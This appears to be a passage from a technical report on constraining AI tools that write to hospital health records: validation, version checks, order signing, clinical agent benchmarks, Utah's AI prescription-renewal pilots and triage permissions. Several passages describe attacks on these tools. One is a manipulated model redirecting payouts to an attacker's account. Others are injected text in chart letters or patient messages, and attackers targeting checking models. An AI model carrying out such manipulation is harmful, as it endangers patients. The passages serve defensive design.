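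Next, the connector checks the values. Both pressures must be numbers in a plausible range, say 50 to 260 for systolic and 20 to 160 for diastolic, although clinicians should choose the limits. The systolic pressure must be higher than the diastolic, and the time must fall within this admission and not be in the future. If a value is out of range, the connector should prompt the nurse to confirm it rather than reject it, since very sick patients can have extreme readings.

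Range checks miss plausible errors. If the nurse says 118 and the model outputs 181, the reading passes, so the nurse should see the numbers before the connector saves them. Weight errors can be more dangerous. If the record lists a 150-pound (68-kilogram) patient at 150 kilograms, a dose calculated from weight will be 2.2 times the correct dose. Many adults weigh 150 kilograms, so the value would pass a range check, and the connector would have to compare it with the patient's previous weight to detect the error.

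Updating an existing entry can overwrite someone else's change, which isn't a risk when a tool adds a new blood pressure reading. For example, a tool might read version 3 of an allergy entry just before a pharmacist changes the severity from mild to severe, creating version 4. If the tool then saves its edited copy of version 3, the pharmacist's change is lost. To prevent this, the connector can state the version it read in FHIR's `If-Match` header, and a server that supports the header will refuse the update if the entry has changed since. The connector should then show the new version to a person, because if the model simply resends its update with the new version number, it will still overwrite the pharmacist's change.

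HL7's guidance on notes advises applications to replace a note by creating a new one that points to the old one. This preserves the earlier text, but a server may ignore the link, and a reader could then find two discharge summaries and not know which is current. The guidance doesn't mention version checks.

A summary can also become outdated before anyone signs it. If the assistant drafts it at nine and a potassium result arrives at eleven, the doctor may sign a summary that lacks the result. The connector can repeat its searches just before the doctor signs and warn them about anything new.

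Duplicates usually come from retries. The server saves the reading, the network fails before the reply arrives, and the connector sends the request again. To prevent a second entry, the connector attaches an identifier and sends an `If-None-Exist` header, so that the server creates the resource only if no other has that identifier. HL7's guidance on notes calls for servers to support this. The connector should generate the identifier when the nurse confirms the reading, because a model that restarts the task might produce a new one. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes a related failure in which an agent that retries or resumes after a crash acts on a single approval several times. The remedy is to count how often the software has used each approval and keep that count outside the prompt.

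To prevent duplicates, Oracle's server updates the existing entry when an application sends an allergy that is already recorded. A tool with permission only to create allergies may therefore be able to change one. Before granting this permission, a hospital should test whether a new "mild" penicillin allergy can replace a "severe" one.

The entry should also carry a label to show that AI wrote it. HL7's guidance allows a device as a note's author and has a standard label for information from patients. But servers can lose labels. Oracle's *Create an allergy intolerance* warns that the server ignores fields it doesn't support, so a label in one of them would disappear without an error. For notes, if the application doesn't name an author, Oracle's server takes the author from the access token, which under delegated access would probably make the doctor the author of the assistant's text. Developers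 should read a test entry back to see what survived. A line in the note itself, stating that the assistant drafted it and who reviewed it, will also survive printing and copying. (FHIR's Provenance records can hold more detail.)

Finally, someone has to be able to reverse the write, which in FHIR usually means changing the entry's status to "entered-in-error". Under HL7's guidance, a server may hide such a note from searches but must keep it available to authorised users who have its identifier. The assistant has no permission to update documents, so a member of staff would make this change in the EHR. The connector should keep a list of every entry it creates so that, if a new version of the model confuses left and right for a week, staff can find all the affected notes. The status change won't recall a letter that has already gone to another practice, so someone has to contact the recipients.

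### Checks that agent frameworks leave out

Developers often build agents with a framework, a library of ready-made code that passes the model's requests to functions. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three such products: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's toolkit for agents. All three let the developer limit which functions or actions an agent can use, but by default none checks whether the particular values in a request are allowed.

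A framework may check the form of the input, for example that an amount is a number. But another patient's identifier has the same form as the right patient's, so this check would not catch a request for the wrong patient. In Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration with an imitation payment system, LangChain ran a request to send a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's own checking program, refused the same request because the account was not on a list that the operator had approved. The list has to come from outside the model, since an attacker who can manipulate the model could otherwise add to it.

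ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorised requests from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. Mellafe Zuvic designed both the program and the tests, none of which involved a hospital, but the gap in the frameworks is easy to confirm from their code. Developers can add their own checks to the frameworks, and later versions may have checks built in.

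An early version of ScopeGate had a bug that could easily occur in a blood pressure check. The program refused any amount above a limit, but it accepted the special value NaN ("not a number") because every "greater than" comparison with NaN is false. The corrected program accepts only finite numbers between two limits, and it refuses any request that causes an error in the check.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

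In 2025, a healthy man in his twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening in London, although he didn't have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the error to a summary in his general practice's records, dated around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. The summary described chest pain and "likely angina due to coronary artery disease", along with type 2 diabetes and a list of drugs with doses, but did not mention tonsillitis. It gave the hospital's name as "Health Hospital", at 456 Care Road in "Health City".

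The practice used Annie, a tool from Anima Health that suggests codes and a summary for each incoming document. A person must review every document before filing it. Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the NHS, said the staff member had spotted the mistake and begun to correct it, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version. He called this a one-off human error.

A human reviewer at the practice did notice the problem, but the software had no control to ensure that the corrected text was the version saved. Asking staff to be more careful wouldn't prevent another distraction. The software could discard the original once a reviewer starts editing, or require another confirmation before saving it.

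Other checks might have stopped the entry earlier. The software could reject any suggested diagnosis that it can't trace to a passage in the incoming document. But the hospital's address looks like sample text, and if a sample letter had got into the patient's file, the diagnosis would have had a source and passed this check. Comparing the name and date of birth on the letter with the patient's might have caught that. The software could also require separate confirmation of new diagnoses, so that saving a page of text doesn't also add diabetes to someone's record.

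The entry was labelled as generated by Annie, which helped the patient find the cause after a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test. Nolan presumes that the invitation came from this entry but doesn't establish it. If it did, correcting the practice's record would not be enough, because the screening service would still have the patient on its list.

### Fixed rules or a second model?

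Some mistakes are hard to describe in a rule, so developers may use a second language model to check the first. Fixed rules need less computing and are harder to manipulate. In Shah and Kathrotia's tests of agent software, none of them medical, most fixed checks took tens of microseconds. A checking model is slower, and it reads some of the same untrusted text as the first model, so an attacker can target both. But it can recognise a paraphrase. In 120 runs with planted faults, fixed checks caught 91.7%, and adding model checks raised this to 98.3%, with no false alarms in either case. Both figures are probably too high, because Shah and Kathrotia planted the kinds of fault that their system was meant to detect.

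Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, made a similar comparison using MedAgentBench, a simulated EHR for testing agents. It has 300 physician-written tasks, 100 patient profiles without identifying details, and 785,207 FHIR records. An agent can use nine functions over at most eight rounds, for example to look up a magnesium level and order a replacement dose. The server acknowledges orders but doesn't save them. An automatic grader compares the agent's answers with reference answers and checks its orders against rules.

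Ghafouri started with 193 correct runs and made 416 copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient or a dose ten times too high. Six openly available models then judged the correct and faulty runs separately. A judge that flags everything would catch every error, so Ghafouri measured how much more often a judge flagged the faulty version:

discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

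When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs, and their discrimination was about zero for errors that left the answer unchanged. Discrimination rose to 0.75 when they also saw the agent's requests, the EHR's replies and the agent's reasoning. Seeing the reasoning didn't help overall, and it made judges worse at noticing wrongly reported values. A checking model should therefore receive the requests and replies, but not the first model's reasoning.

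The table compares the majority vote of the judges with a program of fixed rules that could see the full record.

| Planted error | Cases | Caught by fixed rules | Caught by most judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose wrong by a factor of ten | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
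| False value reported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Order reported but never sent | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |
| All errors | 416 | 71% | 87% |

The rules and the judges together caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader caught 91% but accepted all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. The rules did worst on units and codes, which the model doesn't have to choose when it uses a single-purpose function such as `record_blood_pressure`.

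MedGemma, which Google adapted for medicine from its Gemma 3 model, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. False alarms would also be a problem on a ward. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of actions were faulty, only a quarter of the best judge's warnings would be correct. Staff who get three false warnings for every real one will soon start to ignore them. A hospital could let fixed rules block a write and use the judge's warnings to prompt a closer look.

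The fixed rules' false alarm rate is unknown, because every correct run Ghafouri used had already passed them. The tasks were short, and most of the medication runs came from a script rather than an agent. Each faulty run had a single error, and real mistakes may be more complicated.

The rules and judges together still missed about a dozen errors, all of them false values. They caught every error of the other seven kinds. In some cases a judge detected that the reported value contradicted the record but still rated the run safe. A discharge summary contains many values from the record, but the model doesn't have to write them. For example, it can leave a marked gap for the latest potassium result, and the connector can copy the number, unit and date directly from the laboratory's entry.

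## Orders and prescriptions: separating preparation from signature

A wrong potassium value in a discharge summary harms the patient only if someone acts on it. An order is a request to act, so once a doctor has signed a wrong one, a nurse may give the drug without anyone reconsidering the decision. Hospitals therefore check orders several times before they reach the patient, and most of these checks can catch an AI tool's mistake.

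### From suggestion to execution

| Step | Potassium test | Prescription | What can stop an AI tool's mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | The assistant proposes a test in a week | The assistant proposes a drug and dose | The connector refuses anything outside the permitted list |
| Unsigned order | The EHR holds the order and the laboratory does not see it | The EHR holds the order and the pharmacy does not see it | The doctor changes or deletes it |
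| Signature | The doctor signs and the EHR sends the order | The same | The EHR rejects a signature from anyone without the authority to sign |
| Check | Laboratory staff match the sample to the order | A pharmacist checks the dose, allergies and interactions | The pharmacist queries or refuses the order |
| Execution | Someone takes blood and a machine analyses it | A nurse gives the drug, often after scanning the patient's wristband | The nurse or the patient questions it |

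The later checks are much stronger for drugs than for tests. A pharmacist may ring the doctor about a dose that looks too high, but laboratory staff mostly check that the tube carries the right name and rarely ask whether a week was the right interval. So the doctor's signature is close to the last chance to notice a wrong date on the assistant's potassium test.

An order also gets harder to stop as it moves along. Once the doctor has signed, someone has to cancel the order and check that the cancellation reached the ward or laboratory. Cancelling a prescription already sent to an outside pharmacy takes a separate message, which may arrive after the patient has collected the drug.

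The result of a test after discharge can also be missed, because it arrives when the patient is at home and the doctor who signed the order may be on a different ward. Someone has to see a dangerously high potassium result the same day. The connector can refuse to prepare the test unless the order names the clinician or practice that will receive the result.

### Intent and status

In FHIR, an order's `intent` field records what kind of request it is, and its `status` field records how far it has progressed.

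| `intent` | `status` | What it means for a blood test |
|---|---|---|
| `proposal` | `active` | A current suggestion, which gives nobody permission to act |
| `order` | `draft` | An order that someone is still preparing |
| `order` | `active` | An order that staff may carry out |
| `order` | `revoked` | An order that someone has withdrawn |

The active proposal in the first row is still only a proposal, so laboratory software that checked the status alone could treat the assistant's suggestion as a live order.

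HL7 expects the intent of a request to stay the same, so when a doctor accepts a proposal, the software should create a new resource with the intent `order` and link it to the proposal through the `basedOn` field. The record then shows both what the assistant proposed and what the doctor ordered, which is useful if the doctor changed the date.

However, the program that creates the order fills in both fields, so `active` doesn't prove that anyone signed. If the model or a bug in the connector sets the status to `active`, a server that doesn't check what its callers may write will store a live order. The server should instead use the access token to determine what the caller may write. It can then reject any order from the discharge assistant that is not a draft or a proposal.

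The server has to apply the same rule to updates, because a tool could otherwise create a draft and then make it active. It should also check the `requester` field, where the assistant could enter the name of a doctor who has never seen the order. A hospital can test all this by sending an active order for a fictional patient with the assistant's credential and asking the laboratory whether anything arrived.

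### Epic's public list and CDS Hooks

Epic's public list of interfaces includes operations for preparing orders but none for signing them. Through these interfaces, outside software can read and search signed medication orders but can create only unsigned ones. The same limit applies to new orders for tests and procedures, with an exception for radiotherapy.

The operations for creating unsigned orders are all labeled "CDS Hooks", which is HL7's specification for connecting clinical decision support (CDS) software to an EHR. CDS software advises clinicians while they work. An ordinary FHIR application can call the EHR at any time, but with CDS Hooks the EHR calls the outside service at particular moments.

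Those moments, called "hooks", include opening a chart (`patient-view`), selecting an order (`order-select`) and being about to sign one (`order-sign`). When the doctor reaches a hook, the EHR sends the service some context, such as the patient, the user and any orders in preparation. It can also send a short-lived access token that lets the service read more of the chart.

The service replies with "cards", which the EHR shows to the doctor. A card contains a short message and its source, and may include a suggestion with an action attached. For the discharge assistant, the message might be that the patient is starting a diuretic and has no potassium test planned, and the action would create the test. If the doctor clicks the suggestion, the EHR places an unsigned order alongside the doctor's other orders, and the doctor still has to sign it.

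With this arrangement the assistant only sends a suggestion, and the EHR creates the order after the doctor clicks, so the assistant doesn't need permission to write orders. A hospital that works this way could remove the assistant's permission to create service requests and leave it with read access to existing orders.

Alongside its cards, a CDS Hooks service can return `systemActions`, which are changes it asks the EHR to apply without a click. These are convenient for administrative details, such as adding insurance information to an order the doctor is already preparing. The EHR decides whether to apply them, so a hospital should find out whether its EHR accepts such actions, from which services, and for which kinds of change.

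Removing an order can be as harmful as adding one. Epic's list includes operations to delete unsigned orders, and to update unsigned orders for tests and procedures. If a faulty tool deletes an anticoagulant order that a pharmacist has prepared for the doctor to sign, the doctor may sign the remaining orders without noticing that it is missing. If a tool needs to delete drafts, the hospital should limit it to drafts the tool created.

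The list has a few exceptions. Software can create and update a type of service request called "External Radiotherapy Summary", and can update medication and service requests for prior authorization, which is an insurer's approval before treatment. These operations appear from their names to record treatment given elsewhere or deal with insurers, but a hospital would need to read the specifications to confirm this. It would also need to check the separate service for HL7 version 2 messages, because that standard has its own messages for orders.

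The list covers only part of Epic's interfaces, and the vendor's own AI features don't have to use the same route as outside software. In February 2026, Oracle and Epic both released features that prepare orders. Epic's scribe recommends orders from the recorded consultation, and a clinician reviews and signs them. A hospital using a built-in feature may have no connector of its own where it can add a rule, so it depends on the vendor's settings. A sensible first test is to mention a drug in a mock consultation without deciding to prescribe it, and see what the feature shows the doctor.

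### What a signature proves

American hospitals that treat Medicare patients must ensure that every order carries a date, a time and the authentication of the practitioner who gave it or of another practitioner responsible for the patient. In most EHRs, a doctor who is already signed in can authenticate an order with a click, and an AI agent operating the doctor's session can make the same click.

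The rules for controlled drugs, such as opioids, are stricter. Under 21 CFR Part 1311, a prescriber who signs an electronic prescription for a controlled drug must prove their identity with two of three things: something they know (such as a password), something they are (such as a fingerprint) and something they have (a device separate from the computer). Another person may enter the details, but only the prescriber may sign. The prescriber can sign several of these prescriptions together only if they are all for the same patient.

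This is a good model for AI tools. An agent that has taken over a doctor's session still can't supply the fingerprint or the device, even if it has learned the password. A hospital could require the same step for other dangerous drugs when software has prepared the order. It would have to choose those drugs carefully, since a doctor who has to give a fingerprint forty times a day will soon do it without thinking.

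Two-factor signing shows that the doctor was present, but it doesn't show that the doctor read the order.

### How good are the orders that agents prepare?

In *PhysicianBench*, the simulated EHR described earlier, agents attempt 100 tasks adapted from real consultations between Stanford's primary care doctors and specialists. The tasks have 670 checkpoints in total and take an average of 27 function calls each, whereas MedAgentBench tasks are mostly single steps. To grade an order, software checks the EHR afterwards for a resource with the expected drug, dose and frequency, so an agent gets no credit for only describing the prescription.

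The results, from May 2026, cover 12 models. These are six of them:

| Model | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed in all three attempts | Prescribing tasks completed in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 28.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 18.0% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 18.0% | 26.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 13.0% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 18.7% | 6.0% | 14.1% |
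| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 3.0% | 5.1% |

These figures don't mean that more than half of GPT-5.5's orders were wrong. An agent has to complete a whole task to get credit for it, and there are 6.7 checkpoints per task on average. An agent that passed 89% of checkpoints, independently of one another, would complete only about 46% of tasks:

0.89^6.7 ≈ 0.46

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached wrong conclusions. More often, they completed most of the task but left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Stronger models released since then may do better.

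The inconsistency is more worrying for a hospital. In roughly 29% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded in only one or two of its three attempts. A doctor who has seen the assistant handle a case well can't assume it will prepare the right order for the next patient with the same problem.

The most common failure in placing orders was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a 69-year-old woman with secondary adrenal insufficiency needed an urgent cardiology referral, but did not create one. It also mistook her condition, in which the adrenal glands receive too little stimulation to make cortisol, for the primary form, in which the glands themselves fail. It therefore recommended fludrocortisone, a drug she didn't need and that can lower potassium.

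A doctor who reads "urgent cardiology referral" in a discharge summary will probably assume that the referral exists. The connector can keep the summary from listing referrals or tests that nobody has ordered by building its follow-up section from the orders in the EHR. A potassium test, for example, would then appear there only if there is an order for it.

### Will the doctor notice a mistake?

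People tend to accept automated advice even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. *AI Governance in Health Care*, a briefing by the law firm Baker Donelson, says studies consistently find that clinicians often fail to detect or correct errors in AI documentation. The briefing gives no rate, and the finding concerns documentation rather than drug orders. Drug alerts cause a related problem, because doctors who see many trivial warnings may dismiss a serious one.

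Suppose a hospital's AI tools prepare 1,000 orders a day, that 2% of them are wrong, and that doctors miss 20% of the wrong ones (all three figures are invented). Then

1,000 × 0.02 × 0.20 = 4 wrong orders reach the laboratory or pharmacy each day.

A more accurate model would prevent fewer wrong orders than its error rate suggests, because doctors would probably pay less attention when errors are rare. If the error rate fell to 0.2%, a doctor would see 499 correct orders for each wrong one. If doctors then missed 80% of the errors, 1,000 × 0.002 × 0.80 = 1.6 wrong orders a day would get past them. The model would make a tenth as many errors, but the number that doctors missed would fall by only 60%.

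Doctors may also have a legal reason to agree with the software. In a Brown University study, 652 adults judged a malpractice case in which a radiologist had missed a brain bleed. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), 56.3% sided with the patient when the case involved no AI, and 72.9% did so when an AI had flagged the bleed. That figure fell to 48.8% when people learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, so disclosing how often the AI is wrong seems to help the doctor's case. A doctor who deletes a test suggested by the assistant might similarly worry about having to explain the deletion later.

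The approval screen can make a careful check easier. For the potassium test, it could show the new diuretic, the latest potassium result and the proposed date together, so the doctor doesn't have to search the chart. The doctor could also choose the date from a short list instead of accepting one the assistant has filled in. Choosing takes a few seconds longer, so it makes most sense for the part of the order that software can't check.

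Utah's AI office, working with a state legislator, posted a draft law in November 2026 that tries to define a real review. As Nonalgorithmic describes it, a licensed clinician has to evaluate the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches the patient, and must be able to change or reject it. The draft then lists five arrangements that do not count:

- spot checks that cover some outputs and skip the rest
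- a review that takes place once the patient already has the result
- confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete
- a default under which the action proceeds if the clinician does nothing
- a review by someone whose workload, time or information doesn't allow a proper judgement of each case

The text may change before the legislature's 2027 session, but any hospital could compare its approval screen with the list. A button that signs forty prepared orders at once would probably fail the last point, even though a doctor presses it.

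### Acting alone within a protocol

If doctors approve most prepared orders without much thought, it may be better to ask them less often. Hospitals already do this through standing orders for nurses. A written protocol might let a nurse give potassium when a patient's level falls below a set threshold, without calling a doctor each time. US Medicare rules permit standing orders if the hospital's medical staff and its nursing and pharmacy leaders have approved them, if they follow recognised guidelines, and if the hospital reviews them regularly. A responsible practitioner must still authenticate each resulting order promptly.

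Utah's draft has a category for AI tools that work similarly. These "directive" systems carry out a clinical action under an approved written protocol before a clinician reviews the action.

The argument for carrying out orders without a doctor's signature on each one is strongest when the protocol leaves nothing to decide. A doctor who only confirms that a result of 3.2 is below a threshold of 3.5 adds little but delay, and has less attention left for difficult orders. If 700 of 1,000 daily orders followed fixed rules, doctors could concentrate on the other 300.

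The main objection is that a protocol can use only the facts its writers thought of. A doctor might know that the patient is vomiting and can't keep tablets down, which the software might not have on record. A wrong threshold also affects every patient who meets it that night, whereas a careless doctor signs one wrong order at a time.

A protocol that settles everything also doesn't need a language model, because ordinary software can compare a result with a threshold. A model can still help with facts that exist only in the notes, such as the vomiting, but the hospital should let the model's reading block an order and never justify one. That way, if the model misreads a note, the worst result is an unnecessary message to the doctor.

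### A potassium protocol in software

Suppose the patient on the new diuretic is still on the ward and the morning's potassium result is 3.2 mmol/L, which is slightly low. Potassium is a good test of the idea because too little or too much can disturb the heart's rhythm. The numbers below are illustrative, and a hospital's doctors and pharmacists would have to set their own.

| Limit | Rule in this example | What the rule prevents |
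|---|---|---|
| Drug | Potassium chloride by mouth only | A rapid infusion, which can stop the heart |
| Laboratory value | Latest result between 3.0 and 3.4 mmol/L, from a sample taken in the past 12 hours | Treating a normal or outdated result, or handling a severe case without a doctor |
| Dose | 40 mmol for a result up to 3.2, and 20 mmol for 3.3 or 3.4 | A dose that the model made up |
| Kidney function | Estimated filtration rate of at least 60, measured in the past day | A build-up of potassium that the kidneys can't remove |
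| Other drugs | No other potassium order, and no drug that raises potassium, such as spironolactone | Two treatments adding together |
| Repeats | At most two doses in 24 hours, with a new result after the first | Repeated doses based on the same blood sample |

The developer gives the model a function with no inputs, `replace_potassium()`. The connector identifies the patient from the open chart and reads the results, prescriptions and earlier doses from the EHR. In this case, it finds a potassium of 3.2 from three hours ago, a filtration rate of 74, no conflicting drug and no earlier dose. It creates an order for 40 mmol of potassium and another for a repeat blood test, then notifies the doctor and the nurse.

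If an old letter in the chart contains the sentence "potassium 2.1, give 200 mmol", the model may call the function, but it cannot pass on either number. A second call a minute later fails because there is no new result. The connector must also handle simultaneous calls, since each could check for earlier doses before the other has created its order. It can do this by processing each patient's calls one at a time. If the filtration rate is missing or the potassium result has an unexpected unit, the connector creates no order and asks the doctor to decide.

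These rules let the hospital work out the worst case. Whatever the model outputs, the function can order at most 80 mmol of potassium by mouth in 24 hours, and only for a patient whose recorded kidney function is adequate and whose potassium level was recorded as low before each dose.

The recorded value may still be wrong. If someone takes blood from an arm with a drip in it, the fluid can dilute the sample and make the potassium look low. The software would then treat a shortage that doesn't exist. Another rule could refer the case to a doctor if the result has dropped sharply since the previous test.

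This function needs permission to create active orders, which the discharge assistant must not have. The hospital should give it a separate service account that can create only these two orders. Even then, the hospital could reasonably start with the repeat blood test and leave the drug order for the doctor to sign, because an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than an unnecessary dose.

### Utah's prescription renewals

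Utah has gone further than hospital protocols. Since January 2026, people there have been able to ask Doctronic, an AI service, to renew prescriptions that a clinician had already written. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it did not plan to intervene. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract.

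The AI system renewing prescriptions in Utah can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a drug or change the treatment. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that 190 drugs are permitted and that exclusions include pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections. A patient pays $4, and the system reviews the prescription history and asks clinical questions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reports that outside testers found possible weaknesses when users tried to manipulate the system, but that "hard stops" prevent it from supplying controlled drugs without authorization.

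Utah's AI prescribing pilots reduce human review in stages. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes Doctronic's stages. In October 2026 Utah approved more pilots, including one by August AI for renewals and one by Nolla Health, whose system writes first prescriptions for acne. Hindustan Times' *Utah tests AI prescribing, should India pay attention?* describes August AI's stages, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla's.

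| | Doctronic | August AI | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew existing prescriptions | Renew existing prescriptions | Start or renew acne treatment |
| Permitted drugs | About 190 | Non-controlled drugs that stable adults take long term | 8, all applied to the skin |
| Review before sending | First 250 requests in each group of drugs | First 250 renewals | First 100 patients |
| Review after sending | Next 1,000 in each group | Next 1,000 | Next 400 patients, weekly |
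| Later review | When the system's own rules call for a clinician | At least 5% in each class of drugs | At least 10%, monthly |

If 250 reviews found no serious error, the true rate would be below 3/250, or 1.2%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of thumb used earlier for failure rates. After 1,250 clean reviews, the limit would be 0.24%. That is useful evidence about common mistakes, but 10,000 renewals a year of a popular drug could still include as many as 24 serious errors.

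For at least the pilot's first three months, a licensed practitioner had to authorise every request, although early reports described the pilot as working without doctors. The results for the first five months come from that phase. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. So in about 6.5% of all cases (0.72 × 0.09), the system would have renewed a prescription when the physician disagreed. By the time of its three-month update, the state AI office had received Doctronic's own analyses of such disagreements, with ratings from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk", and no reports of serious safety incidents.

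The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so these results are weak evidence that the system is ready to work alone. The state has begun an independent review. Doctronic also told regulators that its AI had matched physicians' treatment plans in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those cases involved urgent care, which is a different task from renewing prescriptions.

Use has also been modest. Nonalgorithmic, citing the Utah radio station KUER, reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. At most nine drug groups could therefore have reached the 250 requests each needed to end the first stage.

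Utah's medical licensing board asked for a suspension of the state's AI prescribing pilot, complaining that the state hadn't consulted it and that the pilot put residents at risk, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The consumer group Public Citizen objected on clinical grounds in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), arguing that renewing a prescription often requires someone to judge whether blood tests are overdue, side effects have appeared or a newer drug interacts with the old one.

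For example, another 90 days of a diuretic may be fine if a recent test showed normal potassium, but dangerous if nobody has checked. A system that relies on the prescription history and the patient's answers may not have that result. In its *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy examined whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing EHR, and weighed the benefits against how little information clinicians often have when they renew prescriptions elsewhere. This is a fair comparison for an urgent care clinic, but a patient's regular doctor can usually look up the last potassium result.

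The newer renewal pilot deals with some of these criticisms. Utah announced outside evaluators along with the new pilots (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). August AI compares each request with data from Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, and screens for drug interactions, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If required monitoring is missing, the case goes back to a clinician. August AI also needs written approval from regulators before reducing human oversight.

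Utah kept the Doctronic pilot but removed two drugs from its list, and the service was still running in November 2026. Under the state's draft law, Doctronic's later stages would lack meaningful review, because a clinician would see a renewal only after the system had sent it, or not at all. The draft would allow such a system only under a temporary agreement with the state like the one Doctronic has now.

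## Triage: limiting how a tool can change who is seen first

When a tool changes a patient's place in a queue, it doesn't create a medical order, so no doctor signs the change and no pharmacist checks it. Suppose the patient who went home on the new diuretic writes to the hospital a week later about weak legs and a fluttering heart, which can both be signs of low potassium. If a triage tool labels the message "medication question, routine", the message may sit unread over the weekend, even though the tool has written nothing false in the chart.

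Emergency departments provide some evidence that giving patients too low a priority delays their care. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, studied 5,929 patients, some of whom staff had under-triaged, or assigned a less urgent level than they needed. Among patients with a tear in the aorta, the body's largest artery, doctors ordered medication 33.3 minutes later and CT scans 8.9 minutes later for those who were under-triaged. For bleeding around the brain, the delays were 17.6 and 2.4 minutes, respectively. The triage level may not have caused all of the delay, since patients with vague symptoms are harder both to triage and to diagnose.

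For a severe type of heart attack, under-triage made no significant difference to how soon patients had a heart tracing (ECG). Sax and colleagues suggest this is because departments do ECGs quickly and consistently whatever the triage level. A hospital can do the same for other urgent care by making the most urgent steps independent of the priority a tool assigns.

### Emergency scores, worklists and messages

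In an emergency department, a nurse gives each arriving patient an acuity level, for example from 1 (most urgent) to 5 on the Emergency Severity Index. An AI tool can suggest the level from the patient's symptoms and vital signs. EU law classes this use as high-risk. *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)* cites error rates of 14.5% to 33% for triage by nurses, so an imperfect tool could still help.

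Radiology scans wait in a worklist. Triage software checks them for signs of one condition, such as a stroke, and flags the scans with those signs or moves them up the list. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 87 such products, according to *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025).

Tools for patient messages and appointment requests work from text that patients write. A patient who learns that "chest pain" gets a quick reply may start to use the phrase, and a message can contain a prompt injection. The connector should therefore let the model change only the priority of the message it is reading.

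The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found under-triage rates from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage rates from 8% to 29%. The 2% comes from a study that defined under-triage more strictly and may have counted only errors that could cause harm. No study reported a serious adverse event that it attributed to the AI, but several were small, one with only 126 assessments. Patients also don't always act on the result. In one of the reviewed studies, by Judson and colleagues, 53% of patients the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours.

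### Five levels of permission

| Permission | Example | What can happen if the tool is wrong | Suggested control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show a score | "Possible stroke" beside a scan | Staff trust a wrong score | The tool can't write to the queue |
| Propose a level | Level 2 for a nurse to confirm | The nurse accepts it without checking | The level changes only when the nurse confirms |
| Raise priority | Move a scan to the front | Everyone it overtakes waits longer | The software accepts only increases, up to a cap |
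| Lower priority | Change a message from urgent to routine | One patient may wait much longer | A person reviews each case first |
| Close or redirect | Send a message to the billing team | Nobody with clinical training sees it | The case stays in its queue until another team accepts it |

Appointment tools can lower a patient's priority without changing a priority field, for example by moving the patient from Tuesday to a slot three weeks later. The hospital should therefore treat a move to a later slot as a downgrade.

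SMART scopes can't allow a tool to raise a priority without also allowing it to lower one. A scope that lets a tool update a service request lets it change the priority in either direction, along with the rest of the order. The connector can instead give the model a function such as `raise_priority()`, which identifies the case from the message or scan being processed and raises its priority by one level.

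As with any update, the connector has to check that nobody has changed the entry since the tool read it. If a doctor has just moved a scan from "routine" to "stat", the highest level, writing "urgent" would lower its priority even though the change was meant to raise it.

### The raise-only rule in American regulation

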